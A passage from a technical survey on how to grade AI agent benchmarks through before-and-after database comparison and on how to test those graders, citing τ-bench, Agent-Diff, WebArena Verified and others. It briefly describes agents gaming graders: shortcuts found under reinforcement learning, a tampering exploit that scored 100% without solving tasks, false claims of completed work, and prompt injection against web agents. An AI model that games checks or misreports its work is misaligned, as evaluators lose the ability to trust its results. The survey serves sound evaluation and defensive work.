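### Why a log of requests is weaker than a comparison of states

A write request doesn't always change the platform. The terminal agent sent an average of 3.30 write requests per task, and the platform refused 31% of them. In 61.8% of its tasks, the agent sent at least two write requests to the same address, mostly because it was retrying. A rule that treated every repeated request as a duplicate would flag most of its runs, although duplicates were rare. Checking the server's replies helps, but a success code doesn't prove that anything changed, as in the impersonation task.

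One request can also change many records. A server-side script like those the tool-use agent wrote could edit a thousand records, and the log would contain only the requests that created and started the script. The platform's automatic rules can make further changes that nobody requested individually.

Comparing the stored data before and after the run avoids these problems, and it works for web agents too. The log is still worth keeping because it shows refused attempts and changes that the agent made and then reversed, such as a duplicate incident that it deleted before stopping. It also helps show whether the agent or a background job caused a difference.

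### Listing what must not happen

The simplest addition to an existing grader is a negative assertion, a condition that fails the run if a particular unwanted change occurred. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) uses these to stop agents from passing by trying everything, such as emailing everyone in the company when the task names one recipient.

In one of their tasks, a Zoom meeting clashes with an event in Google Calendar. The agent must read a spreadsheet to find out which has priority, add "[RESCHEDULED]" to the title of the other, and post a summary in one Slack channel. The calendar event has priority because the company's chief technology officer is attending. Six negative assertions cover likely mistakes:

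- The calendar event's title must not contain "[RESCHEDULED]".
- Three other Zoom meetings must keep their titles, including one that is already marked as rescheduled.
- Another calendar event, whose description mentions a misleading time, must keep its title.
- The agent must not post anything in the general Slack channel.

These checks are easy to write and rarely fail a correct run, but they catch only the mistakes their author thought of. The published example, which Shepard and Salimans simplified, also includes an event called "Team Standup" that no assertion checks. An agent could delete it and still pass. It could also move the executive meeting to another day and pass, because the assertion about that meeting checks only its title.

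A task author can find more of these gaps by looking at what agents do when they are trained to pass. Shepard and Salimans ran reinforcement learning experiments, in which a model is rewarded for passing, and used the shortcuts the model found to strengthen their graders.

Negative assertions also increase the partial credit an agent can earn for doing nothing, since six of this task's 11 checks already pass before the agent starts. Shepard and Salimans avoid this by giving no partial credit. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), which reports both full and partial scores on a later version of the benchmark, describes scoring that removes credit for conditions that need no work.

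The graders in AppWorld, a set of nine simulated apps, also test for side effects. Bechard and colleagues cite AppWorld and AutomationBench as examples of the tests their own graders would need.

### Requiring an exact set of records

A grader can require a table to contain the expected new records and no others, instead of listing possible mistakes. Two failures in *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 300 tasks on computers and phones, show why this helps. In a simulated bank, an agent submitted the same transfer twice. A check that the transfer exists would pass that run, although the customer has paid double. In a simulated travel app, an agent made five confirmed bookings, but one was a duplicate and a required one was missing. A check that only counted the bookings would also pass that run.

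An exact comparison pairs each expected booking with one actual booking and fails the run if any expected or actual booking is left unmatched. It should compare only the details that matter, such as the flight, date and passenger, because the booking number may differ between correct runs.

Shen and colleagues' simulated apps also keep a permanent record of important events, such as a submitted checkout or a new transfer. Their graders use this record to confirm that an action happened during the current run and to detect duplicates. Searching and opening pages don't count unless the task mentions them, so an agent can look around without penalty.

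This method detects changes only in the tables the grader examines. It would catch a second transfer, but not a changed postal address in the customer's profile.

### Comparing the whole database with an expected one

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) requires the entire final database to be identical to an expected one. The benchmark tests customer service agents for a shop and an airline, with a language model playing the customer. For each task, the task's author writes down the correct changes. Applying these to the starting data gives the expected database (*A Matter of TASTE*, 2026).

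In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money. The only correct change is to return the bottle. An agent that also exchanged the chair would fail because the final state of the database would differ from the expected one, even if no one had written a check specifically for the chair.

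This method requires each task to have exactly one correct outcome. If the instructions don't specify how the customer wants to pay, she may choose a credit card in one run and a gift card in another, and only one choice will match the expected outcome. Yao and colleagues revised the instructions repeatedly to remove such ambiguities. They ran each shop task more than 40 times with a GPT-4 Turbo agent and checked every task that the agent never or rarely passed.

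The database must also respond to the same changes in the same way each time. τ-bench's database does, because it is a simple simulation written in Python. ServiceNow would give each new incident a different ID and creation time, so even two correct runs would leave different databases.

A perfect match still doesn't prove that the agent behaved properly. The shop's policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before returning an item, but an agent that skips this step leaves the same data as one that asks.

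### Checking the differences

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) is more flexible than τ-bench because it can detect unrelated changes without requiring the two databases to be identical. The paper criticizes τ-bench for checking only the target state and not whether unrelated data changed, but this doesn't fit Yao and colleagues' description, in which any unrelated change would make the databases differ.

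Its 224 tasks use copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. The grader saves every table before and after the run and sorts the differences into three groups:

- **Inserted:** the record's ID appears only in the second snapshot.
- **Deleted:** the ID appears only in the first.
- **Updated:** the ID appears in both, but at least one field has changed.

The grader should match records by ID first, because comparing entire rows would report an edited record as one deletion and one insertion.

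The task author then writes assertions about the differences. Each specifies the kind of change, the table, the required field values and the expected number of matching records. The author also lists fields to ignore, such as the time of the last update. If *D* is the set of all differences, *A* the differences that the assertions explain, and *I* those that involve only ignored fields, the run must satisfy

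*D* \ (*A* ∪ *I*) = ∅

In other words, no difference may remain unexplained. The run must also satisfy every assertion, so an agent that changes nothing doesn't pass.

In one task, the agent must find two copies of a text file about Argentina's 2001 economic crisis, delete the misplaced copy and add a tag to the other. A grader that checked only that the tag was present and the misplaced copy was gone would pass an agent that also deleted the rest of the folder. Agent-Diff would find the extra deletions and fail the run. It gives no partial credit to a run with an unexplained change, no matter how many assertions hold.

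### A before-and-after comparison for one incident

For the Ana Ruiz task, suppose that ServiceNow emails the caller whenever someone opens an incident. The agent creates the right incident and closes the one about the printer. The comparison might find these differences:

| Record | Difference | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Incident INC0010042 | Created with caller `a1f3`, priority 2 and "Laptop will not start" | Required |
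| Email log | New message to Ana Ruiz about INC0010042 | Permitted |
| Incident number counter | Rises from 10042 to 10043 | Permitted |
| Incident INC0010038 | Last update changes from 09:00 to 14:32 | Ignored |
| Incident INC0010038 | Status changes from "In progress" to "Closed" | Fail: unrequested change |

The author's rules for this task could be:

```
required:
    1 new incident with caller = a1f3, priority = 2,
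        short description = "Laptop will not start"

permitted:
    up to 1 new email-log entry linked to the new incident
    any increase in the incident number counter
    a new last-login time for the agent's account

ignored fields:
    time of last update, number of updates

any other difference: fail
```

Without the list of permitted changes, the grader would fail every correct run, because each one sends an email and uses up a number. A false fail is easy to notice when no agent ever passes, but harder to notice when it affects only some agents. For example, a web agent may change a saved page setting or an entry in a list of recently viewed records, which a terminal agent would have no reason to change. If the author built the list of permitted changes from a solution that used only the API, the grader would fail web agents for using the website normally.

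A good way to build the list is to complete the task correctly once through the web pages and once through the API, and compare the snapshots each time. The author should also leave the platform idle for as long as a typical run, to see which changes the platform makes on its own.

Scheduled jobs can make many such changes. Suppose a job closes all incidents resolved more than a week ago. If the snapshot is two months old, the job may close dozens of incidents while the agent is working, and the grader will treat each closure as an unrequested change. The author can set the platform's clock to the snapshot date or let the job finish before taking the "before" snapshot.

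Broader exceptions can prevent false fails, but they can also hide real damage. A check that ignored every date field would miss an agent moving a meeting or changing a payment deadline. Permitting any new email would pass an agent that wrote to the whole company. The email rule above therefore allows only one message and requires it to be linked to the new incident.

The grader should also read protected values from the "before" snapshot instead of hard-coding them. *AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested graders written by language models on Agent-Diff's simulated services. In one task, the agent had to assign a garden plot to someone without changing the plot's status. The status was "Active" when the model wrote the grader, but "Dormant" in another version of the starting data. One grader hard-coded "Active", so on the second version it failed a correct result and passed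 one in which the status had wrongly changed to "Active".

### When one change sets off others

Agent-Diff's strict rule is easier to apply to its simulated services than to a real platform. Pysklo and colleagues treat notifications and other internal side effects as irrelevant, so the simulated services don't have to reproduce them. A company's ServiceNow instance, by contrast, may have thousands of automatic rules, many of which change business records.

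*World of Workflows* describes a ServiceNow test environment with over 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows. A business rule usually acts immediately, for example by setting one field according to the value of another. A workflow can carry out several steps across different tables. Two of the workflows deal with equipment and security clearance:

1. When someone assigns equipment to an employee who then has more than three items, the first workflow lowers the employee's clearance by one level.
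2. When an employee's clearance changes, the second workflow takes away any equipment that requires a higher level.

Suppose an employee has clearance level 3 and three items, one of them a laptop that requires level 3. An agent assigns a monitor that requires only level 1. The request succeeds, and the monitor is within the employee's clearance. But the database now contains three changes:

| Record | Field | Before | After | Cause |
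|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Assigned to | Nobody | Employee | Agent |
| Employee | Clearance level | 3 | 2 | First workflow |
| Laptop | Assigned to | Employee | Nobody | Second workflow |

A log of the agent's requests would contain only the first change. A strict comparison would find all three and fail the run, although the platform followed the company's rules.

The task author has to decide which consequences are acceptable. If the task was only to assign the monitor, the lower clearance is unavoidable, and the grader should permit a drop of exactly one level. Losing the laptop is more debatable. If the user also asked the agent to make sure the employee kept their existing equipment, the run should fail, because the agent could have noticed the conflict and reported it instead of assigning the monitor.

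The grader should permit an automatic change only if it affects the expected record and follows from a change that the task required, rather than permit every change that a workflow makes. An agent that assigned the monitor to the wrong employee could set off the same two workflows, and that person's laptop would disappear too.

Some tasks in *World of Workflows* avoid part of this problem by stating constraints, such as that flagged articles should not be published. The grader can then check whether the final data violates the constraint, regardless of whether the agent or a workflow caused the violation.

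Such a failure may reflect missing information more than poor judgement. Normally, the agents see only the replies to their requests, which don't mention what the workflows did. When they could also see a log of the resulting database changes, their success rate rose by up to seven times. Before blaming an agent for an unwanted consequence, the author should check that it could have found out about the rule.

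The same kind of log could help a grader. Each entry contains the table, column, old value and new value, so the grader wouldn't have to copy and compare thousands of tables. The log can also contain changes the agent later reversed. However, collecting it can be slow and often requires extra privileges, and it only helps if it covers every table that matters.

The grader should make this comparison for failed runs as well. Reintjes and colleagues define the permitted and forbidden changes as part of each task, partly because a failed attempt can leave lasting changes. An agent that fails to create Ana's incident and also closes her printer incident leaves her worse off than one that just gives up, but both runs would get the same grade if the grader recorded only pass or fail.

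## Testing the grader before using it

The grader for the Ana Ruiz task now compares stored values, separates new records from old ones and permits a list of side effects. Each of these parts can contain a bug, and a wrong "pass" looks the same as a right one. The task's author can find many such bugs before testing any agents by grading a few runs whose correct grade is obvious.

### Five runs with an obvious grade

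| Run | Example | Correct grade | What a wrong grade exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | The agent stops at once, without a reply | Fail | Conditions that are true from the start |
| Reference solution | A script creates the incident through the API, with high impact and medium urgency | Pass | A faulty query, an impossible task or a broken platform |
| Second valid solution | A person fills in the web form, with medium impact and high urgency | Pass | A grader that accepts only the reference solution's route or values |
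| Near miss | The incident is right except that its priority is "Critical" | Fail | A missing or loose condition |
| False claim | The agent changes nothing but replies that it has created INC0010042 | Fail | A grader that trusts the reply |

The grader's author needs to test it on both cases it should fail and cases it should pass, because a grader that failed everything would get three of these five right, and one that passed everything would get the other two right.

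In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) found official graders that pass an agent that does nothing. They examined 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench, a later version of τ-bench. On 24 of them, the correct solution leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes the database comparison. On 23 of those, the grader checked nothing else and gave the agent full marks. For tasks like these, the grader also has to check the agent's reply.

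A reference solution can fail because of a fault outside the grader. Zhang and colleagues ran the solutions supplied with Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Of 66 solutions, 22 failed their own tests, 10 produced no result, and the environment for one would not build. They attributed these problems to their own setup and excluded all 33 tasks. Without this test, they would have counted the problems as failures by the agents.

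The second valid solution should differ from the first wherever the task allows. Using the web form also tests the list of permitted changes.

Each near miss should contain only one mistake. If an incident has both the wrong caller and the wrong priority, the grader may reject it for the caller, and the author won't learn that the priority check is missing. Reading the grader's stated reason also helps. Zhang and colleagues generated near misses automatically by removing one step from the reference solution or changing one value slightly. On 33 of the τ²-bench tasks, the grader rejected an agent that took no action, but it accepted at least one near miss. It caught an average of only 53% of the near misses on those tasks.

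The false claim can be subtler than a made-up incident number. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the agent had to check a customer's identity. A grader written by a language model passed a run because the conversation contained a date of birth, even though the database had no record of an identity check.

Two more tests show whether the author has tried enough cases. The first is to delete a condition from the grader and grade all the runs again. Without the priority condition, the "Critical" incident should pass. If no grade changes, none of the runs tested that condition. The second is to grade each run several times from the same state, which matters most when the grader is a language model. On MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark that uses a model as its judge, Zhang and colleagues got different grades for identical input on 72 of 500 tasks.

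An agent could also pass by tampering with the grader or its evidence. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on three coding and command-line benchmarks without solving any tasks. It worked because the graders ran their tests in an environment that the agent's work could modify, and relied on the output. A state-based grader is safer if it runs on a separate machine and uses a login that the agent can't read. The author should confirm this from inside the agent's environment, with the agent's permissions.

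### WorkArena's scripted solutions

Drouin and colleagues wrote a reference solution, which they call an oracle, for every WorkArena task. Each oracle is a script that completes the task in the browser using Playwright, a browser automation tool. They give three uses for these scripts. A working script proves that the task is possible. It can also provide correct examples for agents that learn from demonstrations. If a script stops working after a ServiceNow update, the maintainers know which task to repair.

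*WorkArena++* builds longer workflows by joining the scripts and graders of simpler tasks. Onboarding an employee, for example, combines creating a user with ordering a laptop. This saves a lot of work, but a mistake in a simple grader will affect every workflow that uses it. The scripts can also record thousands of correct runs as training data. To keep test and training data separate, the benchmark reserves the task versions with seeds 0 to 9 for evaluation.

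A reference solution can't expose a mistake that its author also made in the grader. Someone who misreads ERPNext's `so_required` field may make the same error in both, and the solution will then pass. Another valid solution should therefore come from a second person who has seen only the task's instructions. WorkArena's reference scripts work only through the browser, so a benchmark that includes terminal agents also needs scripts that use the API.

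### How grader errors change a score

Once real agents have run, people should review samples of both the passes and the failures, because they can find errors that nobody thought to test for. They should judge each run before seeing its grade, and the samples should include every kind of agent.

Suppose an agent really succeeds on a share *p* of its tasks. The grader wrongly fails a share *b* of the successes and wrongly passes a share *a* of the failures. The observed success rate is then

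observed rate = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

With *p* = 0.70, *b* = 0.11 and *a* = 0.02, this gives 0.623 + 0.006 = 0.629, or 62.9%. For 1,000 runs, the numbers would be:

| | Graded as pass | Graded as fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really succeeded | 623 | 77 | 700 |
| Really failed | 6 | 294 | 300 |
| Total | 629 | 371 | 1,000 |

Reviewers would find about one mistake in 100 passes and about 21 in 100 failures, so checking only the passes would make this grader look nearly perfect. Even if they found no mistakes in 100 passes, up to about 3% of all passes could still be wrong.

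If the reviews give good estimates of *a* and *b*, the author can work backwards to the true rate:

*p* = (observed rate − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

For this example, that is 0.609 / 0.87 = 0.70.

The same grader affects the scores of strong and weak agents differently. An agent that really succeeds 90% of the time would score 80.3%, because the grader would wrongly reject some of its many successes. One that succeeds 10% of the time would score 10.7%. The true gap of 80 points would shrink to about 70, but the better agent would still rank first.

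The ranking becomes unreliable when the grader's error rates differ between agents. Suppose a web agent and a terminal agent both succeed on 75% of tasks. The grader never passes a failed run, but it wrongly fails 2% of the web agent's successes and 15% of the terminal agent's, perhaps because some of its checks need an open page. The web agent then scores 73.5% and the terminal agent 63.8%, a gap of almost ten points between equally good agents.

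Running the agents again would not reveal this. Bechard and colleagues repeated parts of their evaluation three times, and success rates had a standard deviation of 0.5 to 2.2 points, which measures how much the agents vary from run to run. A grader that always rejects the same correct work would produce the same false gap every time, and the small variation would make the gap look more trustworthy.

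### Graders written by language models

Writing and testing a grader for each of several hundred tasks is slow, so developers have started asking language models to do it. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, tested how well this works. They gave 19 models the instructions and environments for 222 tasks from six benchmarks, and each model had to write a grader for every task. They then ran these graders on 4,993 cases that the models hadn't seen:

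- 222 reference solutions
- 1,344 other valid solutions
- 2,629 ordinary errors, such as near misses and unfinished work
- 798 attempts to deceive or interfere with the grader

Depending on the model, the graders accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of valid solutions but rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid ones. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, accepting 67.4% of valid solutions and rejecting 94.6% of invalid ones. Tasks that depend on the environment's state or the agent's interactions with it were the hardest. On those tasks, the models accepted an average of only 27.7% of valid solutions.

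In the detailed records for nine of the models, between 87.9% and 96.0% of each model's false fails came from graders that rejected every case for their task. Rejecting everything also makes a grader look secure. On the state tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's graders rejected every attack, but they accepted only 23.0% of the valid solutions.

In one banking task, the agent had to submit a credit card application and record why the customer had wanted to close an account. GPT-6 Astra's grader had a list of permitted tools, but the list omitted a tool that only reads a customer's past disputes. The grader treated any use of this tool as an unauthorised change and rejected all nine valid solutions.

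The models could test their own graders, and Yin and colleagues examined 16 cases in which this had not helped. In eight, the model had tried only solutions that its mistaken rule allowed. Testing a valid solution that took a different route might have exposed the mistake. In the other eight, the model never got a correct solution to pass but submitted the grader anyway. Running the reference solution would have exposed the faulty grader in all eight. The models did not have the reference solutions, but a benchmark's author usually does, so these results probably understate what a model can do with an author's help.

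Human-written graders need the same tests. Yin and colleagues started with 267 tasks and dropped 45 for faults in the original materials. In 35 of these, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. Zhang and colleagues also found that official graders were more often too lenient than too strict, although audits of WebArena's original graders found many more false fails than false passes.

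AgentProofBench, by Ning and colleagues, tests whether a generated grader still works when the starting data changes. Its 97 tasks use Agent-Diff's simulated services. For 48 of the tasks, they had two DeepSeek models, Flash and Pro, each write two graders per task, for a total of 96 graders per model. They tested the graders on the original data and on a second version in which the same instruction required a different result. For example, a name in the instruction might now belong to another user.

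On the original data, 89 of Flash's graders and 83 of Pro's graded every outcome correctly. On the changed data, 83 and 81 did. Ning and colleagues then added a harder case, which reused a solution that was right for the original data but wrong for the changed data. This exposed three more faulty graders, leaving 82 and 79. One of the three had graded all 12 of its earlier cases correctly but overlooked a missing file in the new one.

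A grader's accuracy on the changed data also helped predict whether an agent under its control would deliver correct work. In 44 trials, one of Pro's graders decided whether the agent's work was finished and could send the agent back up to twice. Each trial restarted the agent from two points, one partway through the task and one after it had stopped. In 33 trials, the grader had made no mistakes on the changed data, and the agent delivered correct work from both points in 32 of them. In the other 11 trials, the grader had made mistakes, and the agent delivered correct work from both points in only one.

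In one of those 11, the agent had correctly assigned work to the current Backend team, but the grader still checked for the old one. After the grader rejected this, the agent moved two issues to the old team, and the grader accepted the result. Telling every agent to keep checking its work gave better results overall than using the graders. The trials covered only 22 tasks. Both DeepSeek models ran with thinking mode off, so stronger models might write better graders.

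A model that judges each run afresh makes different mistakes from a written grader. On tasks involving collections of items, Ning and colleagues compared graders written by Flash with Flash as a judge that could query the same data, using 36 correct results and 99 wrong ones. The last column below applies the formula to an agent whose true success rate is 70%.

| Grader | Correct results accepted | Wrong results accepted | Score for a true rate of 70% |
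|---|---|---|---|
| Program written by Flash | 77.8% | 3.5% | 55.5% |
| Flash as judge | 98.6% | 31.7% | 78.5% |

Ning and colleagues deliberately made these wrong results hard to detect, so the judge might do better on ordinary failures. Still, a developer who used both methods on the same agent could get scores that differ by 23 points, with neither close to the correct score.

Many of the generated graders' mistakes were easy to repair. Ning and colleagues looked at 149 false fails from 22 graders, and 109 came from how the platform stored or identified a value. With help from a stronger model, they corrected the graders so that all 149 passed. The corrected graders also rejected all 18 wrong results available for testing. Four of the graders had no wrong results to test against, so nobody knows whether those four had become too lenient.

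### Agreement is not accuracy

Another way to check a grader is to compare it with a second one. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) tests web agents on websites styled after different periods of the internet. It grades 229 of its 231 goals by comparing the agent's reply with a stored answer, using fixed rules for text, numbers and lists. These rules disagreed with a GPT-5.1 judge on one of 768 runs, an agreement rate of 99.87%.

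But the judge had passed 757 of those runs, or 98.57%, so a grader that passed everything would have agreed with it just as often. The fixed rules were clearly better, since they disagreed with the judge only once and so caught at least ten of the eleven runs it failed. Eleven failures are still far too few for a good estimate of the false-pass rate. The runs were probably also easier to grade than usual, because the agent that produced them had received the expected answers in advance.

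The comparison also can't reveal a wrong stored answer, because the judge and the rules both use it and will agree on the wrong grade. Adding more judges doesn't solve this. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also agreed with GPT-5.1 on at least 99.87% of the runs, but they were judging the same few failures.

Comparing grades with human judgement is more informative. On 200 randomly chosen runs, a person agreed with the judge 98.5% of the time. This is direct evidence that the judge is reliable, but only indirect evidence that the fixed rules are.

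Ishmam and Marino's tests of the rules themselves are stronger evidence. For each goal, the rules had to accept the stored answer and three correct replies with different wording, and reject three near misses. They also had to reject the stored answers to other goals, which catches rules that accept almost anything. A language model then tried to write correct replies that would fail and wrong ones that would pass. During this work, Ishmam and Marino found and corrected five wrong stored answers, which agreement between the two graders would not have exposed.

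### Repairs after release

Some errors appear only after many different agents have attempted the tasks. OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, came out in April 2024 after four rounds of checks that took more than 400 hours. Companies and research groups still reported about 300 problems over the next 15 months, according to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). A team of about ten people spent roughly two months fixing them.

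Many of the problems came from valid solutions that the authors had not expected. One task asks for double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document. The empty line between them may change too, depending on how the agent selects the text, and the grader should accept either result. Another task asks the agent to join two CSV files (simple text tables) but doesn't say what to do with the second header row. The authors had also marked changing VS Code's background as impossible, although an extension can do it.

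Other problems came from outside the graders. Websites changed their layouts or blocked the agents. In one task, the setup script moved the cursor by pressing the down key eight times, which failed if the word processor hadn't finished loading.

XLANG Lab mostly corrected the graders and left the instructions alone, to keep new scores as close as possible to the old ones. It also published a log of the fixes. Before that, many people who found errors never reported them. Some made their own changes to the tasks, in some cases to get higher scores, so two groups could report results on "OSWorld" after using different tests.

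Every repair can introduce the opposite error. If the author loosens a check to accept a valid solution, an almost correct solution may start to pass too. The author should therefore add the valid solution to the permanent set of test runs and regrade the whole set after each change. Anyone who has saved the final database states can also regrade earlier agents with the corrected grader, without running them again.

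## Converting WebArena and WorkArena tasks to platform-state checks

WebArena and WorkArena supply working software, test data and hundreds of goals, so replacing their graders takes much less work than building a new benchmark. Three teams have converted some or all of these tasks since late 2025. El Hattami, Thakkar and colleagues (2025) produced WebArena Verified to grade web agents more reliably. Bechard and colleagues converted 522 tasks for the StarShell benchmark to compare agents with and without browsers. A team mostly at UC Berkeley built Baya, an agent that works through APIs, and rebuilt the grading because WebArena Verified's checks could fail the agent for correct work.

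### Recorded requests in place of page checks

El Hattami and colleagues reviewed all 812 WebArena tasks by hand, correcting stored answers and rewriting unclear goals. They also replaced the page checks with network-trace checks, which read a recording of the browser's traffic in the HTTP Archive (HAR) format.

According to ServiceNow's *Evaluation*, every task has one check on the agent's structured reply, and some also have network-trace checks. Tasks that change something or open a page typically need a network-trace check. For tasks that ask a question, checking the reply may be enough.

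To write a network-trace check, the task's author describes the request that a successful agent's browser should send. In one example from ServiceNow's *Network Event-Based Evaluation*, the agent must run a sales report for February 2023. The grader looks for a request to `/reports/sales` with the start date 02/01/2023 and end date 02/28/2023, and ignores parts of the address that vary between runs, such as the session ID. An agent that entered both dates but never ran the report would fail because its browser would not have sent the request.

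Renaming a button or moving a form usually leaves the request unchanged, so these checks keep working after many redesigns that would break a page check. They can still break if an upgrade changes the request's address or the form's field names.

The biggest practical advantage is that researchers can grade a saved run without a running website, because the grader needs only the agent's reply and the recording. If someone later discovers that a task had the wrong end date, they can correct it and regrade every saved run. With WebArena's original page checks, they would need the website as each agent left it.

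A network-trace check can also depend on how the agent reached a page. In another of ServiceNow's examples, the agent must open a product's page, and the request must include a "referer" header showing that the browser came from the search page. An agent that typed the product's address directly would send no such header and fail, even though it reached the right page. This condition is optional and makes sense only if the task is to use the search function.

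### A request is not a stored record

El Hattami and colleagues write in their abstract that they "verify backend state for state-changing tasks". Backend state normally means the data stored on the server, but the graders in the project's documentation never query it. According to ServiceNow's *NetworkEventEvaluator*, they compare the request's address, method, headers and submitted data, and the status code of the reply. The graders therefore check the data change only indirectly, by confirming that the agent sent the right request and that the server appeared to accept it.

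A check for status 302 can often distinguish a saved form from a rejected one. Many websites answer an accepted form with status 302, which sends the browser to a new page, and answer a rejected one by showing the form again with status 200.

But the two kinds of evidence can lead to different grades. Suppose the task is to post one question on WebArena's New York forum. The network-trace check examines only the last request sent to the right address, which must contain the right text and have received a 302 response. The state-based grader queries the forum's data and requires exactly one matching new post. An agent that posts the question twice can therefore pass the first check and fail the second.

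| What the agent did | Network-trace check | Query of the stored posts |
|---|---|---|
| Filled in the form but never submitted it | Fail | Fail |
| Submitted a form that the site rejected | Fail | Fail |
| Submitted the right post once | Pass | Pass |
| Submitted the right post, then deleted it | Pass | Fail |
| Submitted the right post twice | Pass | Fail |
| Created the right post through an API | Fail | Pass |

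The duplicate passes the network-trace check because none of the documented settings limits the number of matching requests. The deleted post passes because the deletion is a separate request to a different address. An author could add checks for both mistakes, but would have to anticipate the mistakes.

By default, the check expects a GET request, the kind that fetches a page, and a reply with status 200. If an author changed GET to POST for a form but forgot to change the expected status, the check would fail an accepted post and could pass a rejected one on a site like this.

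### How many false fails the audit removed

El Hattami and colleagues report that WebArena Verified "reduces false negatives by approximately 11%" for the one baseline agent they evaluated. A false negative is a successful run graded as a failure. The wording suggests a relative reduction, such as from 100 false negatives to 89, but people sometimes write "11%" when they mean 11 percentage points.

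Experts who reviewed WebArena runs for Lù and colleagues found that the original grader had wrongly failed 55 of 119 successes, or 46%. Cutting these false fails by 11% would leave about 49, and cutting the rate by 11 percentage points would leave about 42, so most of the errors would remain either way. Those runs came from different agents, though, and the effect of the audit depends on how an agent words its replies. An agent that always answers in full sentences should benefit more than one that returns only the requested value.

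Running all 812 tasks is expensive, so the team selected a smaller set, WebArena Verified Hard, but its size is also unclear. The abstract says it has 137 tasks and cuts evaluation cost by 83%, which matches the share of tasks left out. ServiceNow's *Hard Subset* lists 258 tasks, which would leave out only 68%. The two numbers probably describe different versions, so anyone who reports a score on the hard subset should state how many tasks it had.

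For the larger version, the team estimated each task's difficulty from the runs of eight agents, then took up to three tasks from each category, or two if the category was easy. This keeps the set varied, but it is less difficult than its name suggests, as only 48.1% of its tasks have a predicted success rate of 20% or less. The set leaves out tasks that use only the map site, because the audit found "contamination issues" with them.

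### From WorkArena and WebArena to StarShell

A terminal agent leaves no browser recording, so network-trace checks would not have worked for the StarShell study. Bechard and colleagues reused WebArena Verified's GitLab container but wrote graders that query the platform.

The 330 ServiceNow tasks consist of ten seeds of each of WorkArena's 33 task types. This sampling raised the share of catalogue orders from 18% in WorkArena's full set to 27%, and lowered the share of form tasks from 25% to 15%. The 192 GitLab tasks are spread very unevenly across 28 types. For example, 20 tasks are requests to create a repository, and only one is a request for the user's to-do list.

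The conversion had four steps, which are easiest to follow on a sorting task.

Bechard and colleagues give no agent a start page or a direct link to a record, so every agent has to find the right part of the platform from the goal alone. In WorkArena, an agent starts with the relevant list already open in its browser. A terminal agent has no browser, and giving it the page's address would reveal which table to use.

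**The goal should be unambiguous.** "Sort the list by priority" only makes sense when a list is already open, so the new goal is "sort the incident list by priority". This goal still needs a sort direction. ServiceNow stores "Critical" as 1, so ascending order puts the most urgent incidents first, but a user might expect the opposite.

WorkArena's grader examined the list in the browser. StarShell replaces that grader with one that takes a URL from the agent's reply and checks it against the expected result.

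**Reset the platform.** The test program restores the snapshot before each task, so every agent starts with the same incidents.

| | WorkArena | StarShell |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Browser open on the incident list | No start page |
| Goal | "Sort the list by priority" | "Sort the incident list by priority" |
| Evidence | The order of the list on the page | A URL in the agent's reply |
| Example of a correct result | A page with the most urgent incidents first | `/incident_list.do?sysparm_query=ORDERBYpriority` |

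Some sorting tasks use several columns. To sort by priority and then put the newest incidents first within each priority, the end of the URL would be:

```
ORDERBYpriority^ORDERBYDESCopened_at
```

Swapping the two parts would sort by date first and produce a different list. So the grader has to compare the order of the sorting conditions, but it can ignore the order of filter conditions.

WebArena's GitLab task "Open my todos page" needed less rewriting. The goal already names the page, and in the version ServiceNow published with WebArena Verified, the agent starts on GitLab's home page, so removing the start page loses little information. WebArena graded navigation tasks like this one by the browser's final address, and WebArena Verified checks for a recorded visit to `/dashboard/todos`. StarShell's to-do task appears to be the same task, and an agent should be able to pass it by replying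 with the page's address.

The conversion makes more difference for tasks that change data. Fifteen of StarShell's GitLab tasks involve inviting a user. Suppose the goal is "Add Ana Ruiz to the website project as a developer." A page check would look for her name and role on the project's member page, and a network-trace check would look for the form request that added her. A state-based grader fetches the project's member list from GitLab's API before and after the run. She must be missing from the first list and have access level 30, the code for a developer, in the second.

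Bechard and colleagues warn that their success rates are not directly comparable with published WorkArena or WebArena results. Their changes probably push scores in different directions. Removing the start page makes tasks harder, clearer goals make them easier, and the new graders may correct both false passes and false fails. A web agent that scored 60% on WorkArena and 70% on StarShell's ServiceNow tasks might not have improved.

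Researchers could separate these effects by running the same agent on the original tasks and then making one change at a time. The StarShell study compares different kinds of agent on the converted tasks only. The lack of an older baseline matters less for this comparison because every agent got the same goals and graders.

### Baya and the missing browser request

Baya, described in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, is designed to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page to take control of an agent. Baya's language model writes a complete Python program before the agent reads anything from the website. The program then runs against the site, so malicious text on a page can't add actions to the program.

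The program calls functions that the team prepared for each website. Each function uses the site's API if it has a suitable one, and otherwise operates a separate browser in the background. WebArena's forum software, Postmill, has only 16 API operations, enough for about a third of the forum tasks, so the team had to write browser functions for actions such as voting and replying.

When Baya creates a forum post, WebArena Verified may check for a particular form submission and a reply with status 302. The benchmark's own browser never sends that request, and if one of Baya's functions submits the form through its background browser, the submission happens outside the recorded session. The grader can therefore fail the run even though the post is on the forum with the right title and text.

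Recording Baya's own traffic would not fully solve the problem. ServiceNow's grader identifies page visits and form submissions by headers that browsers add, such as `sec-fetch-dest: document`. A Python program that calls an API normally doesn't send these headers, and its request may also differ from the browser's in address, method or data format. An author could list the API request as a second acceptable request, but would need another entry for every other valid route.

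Baya's developers instead combined parts of both WebArena versions. They used WebArena Verified's revised goals and corrected answers, checking and correcting the answers again where necessary. They then adapted the grading as follows:

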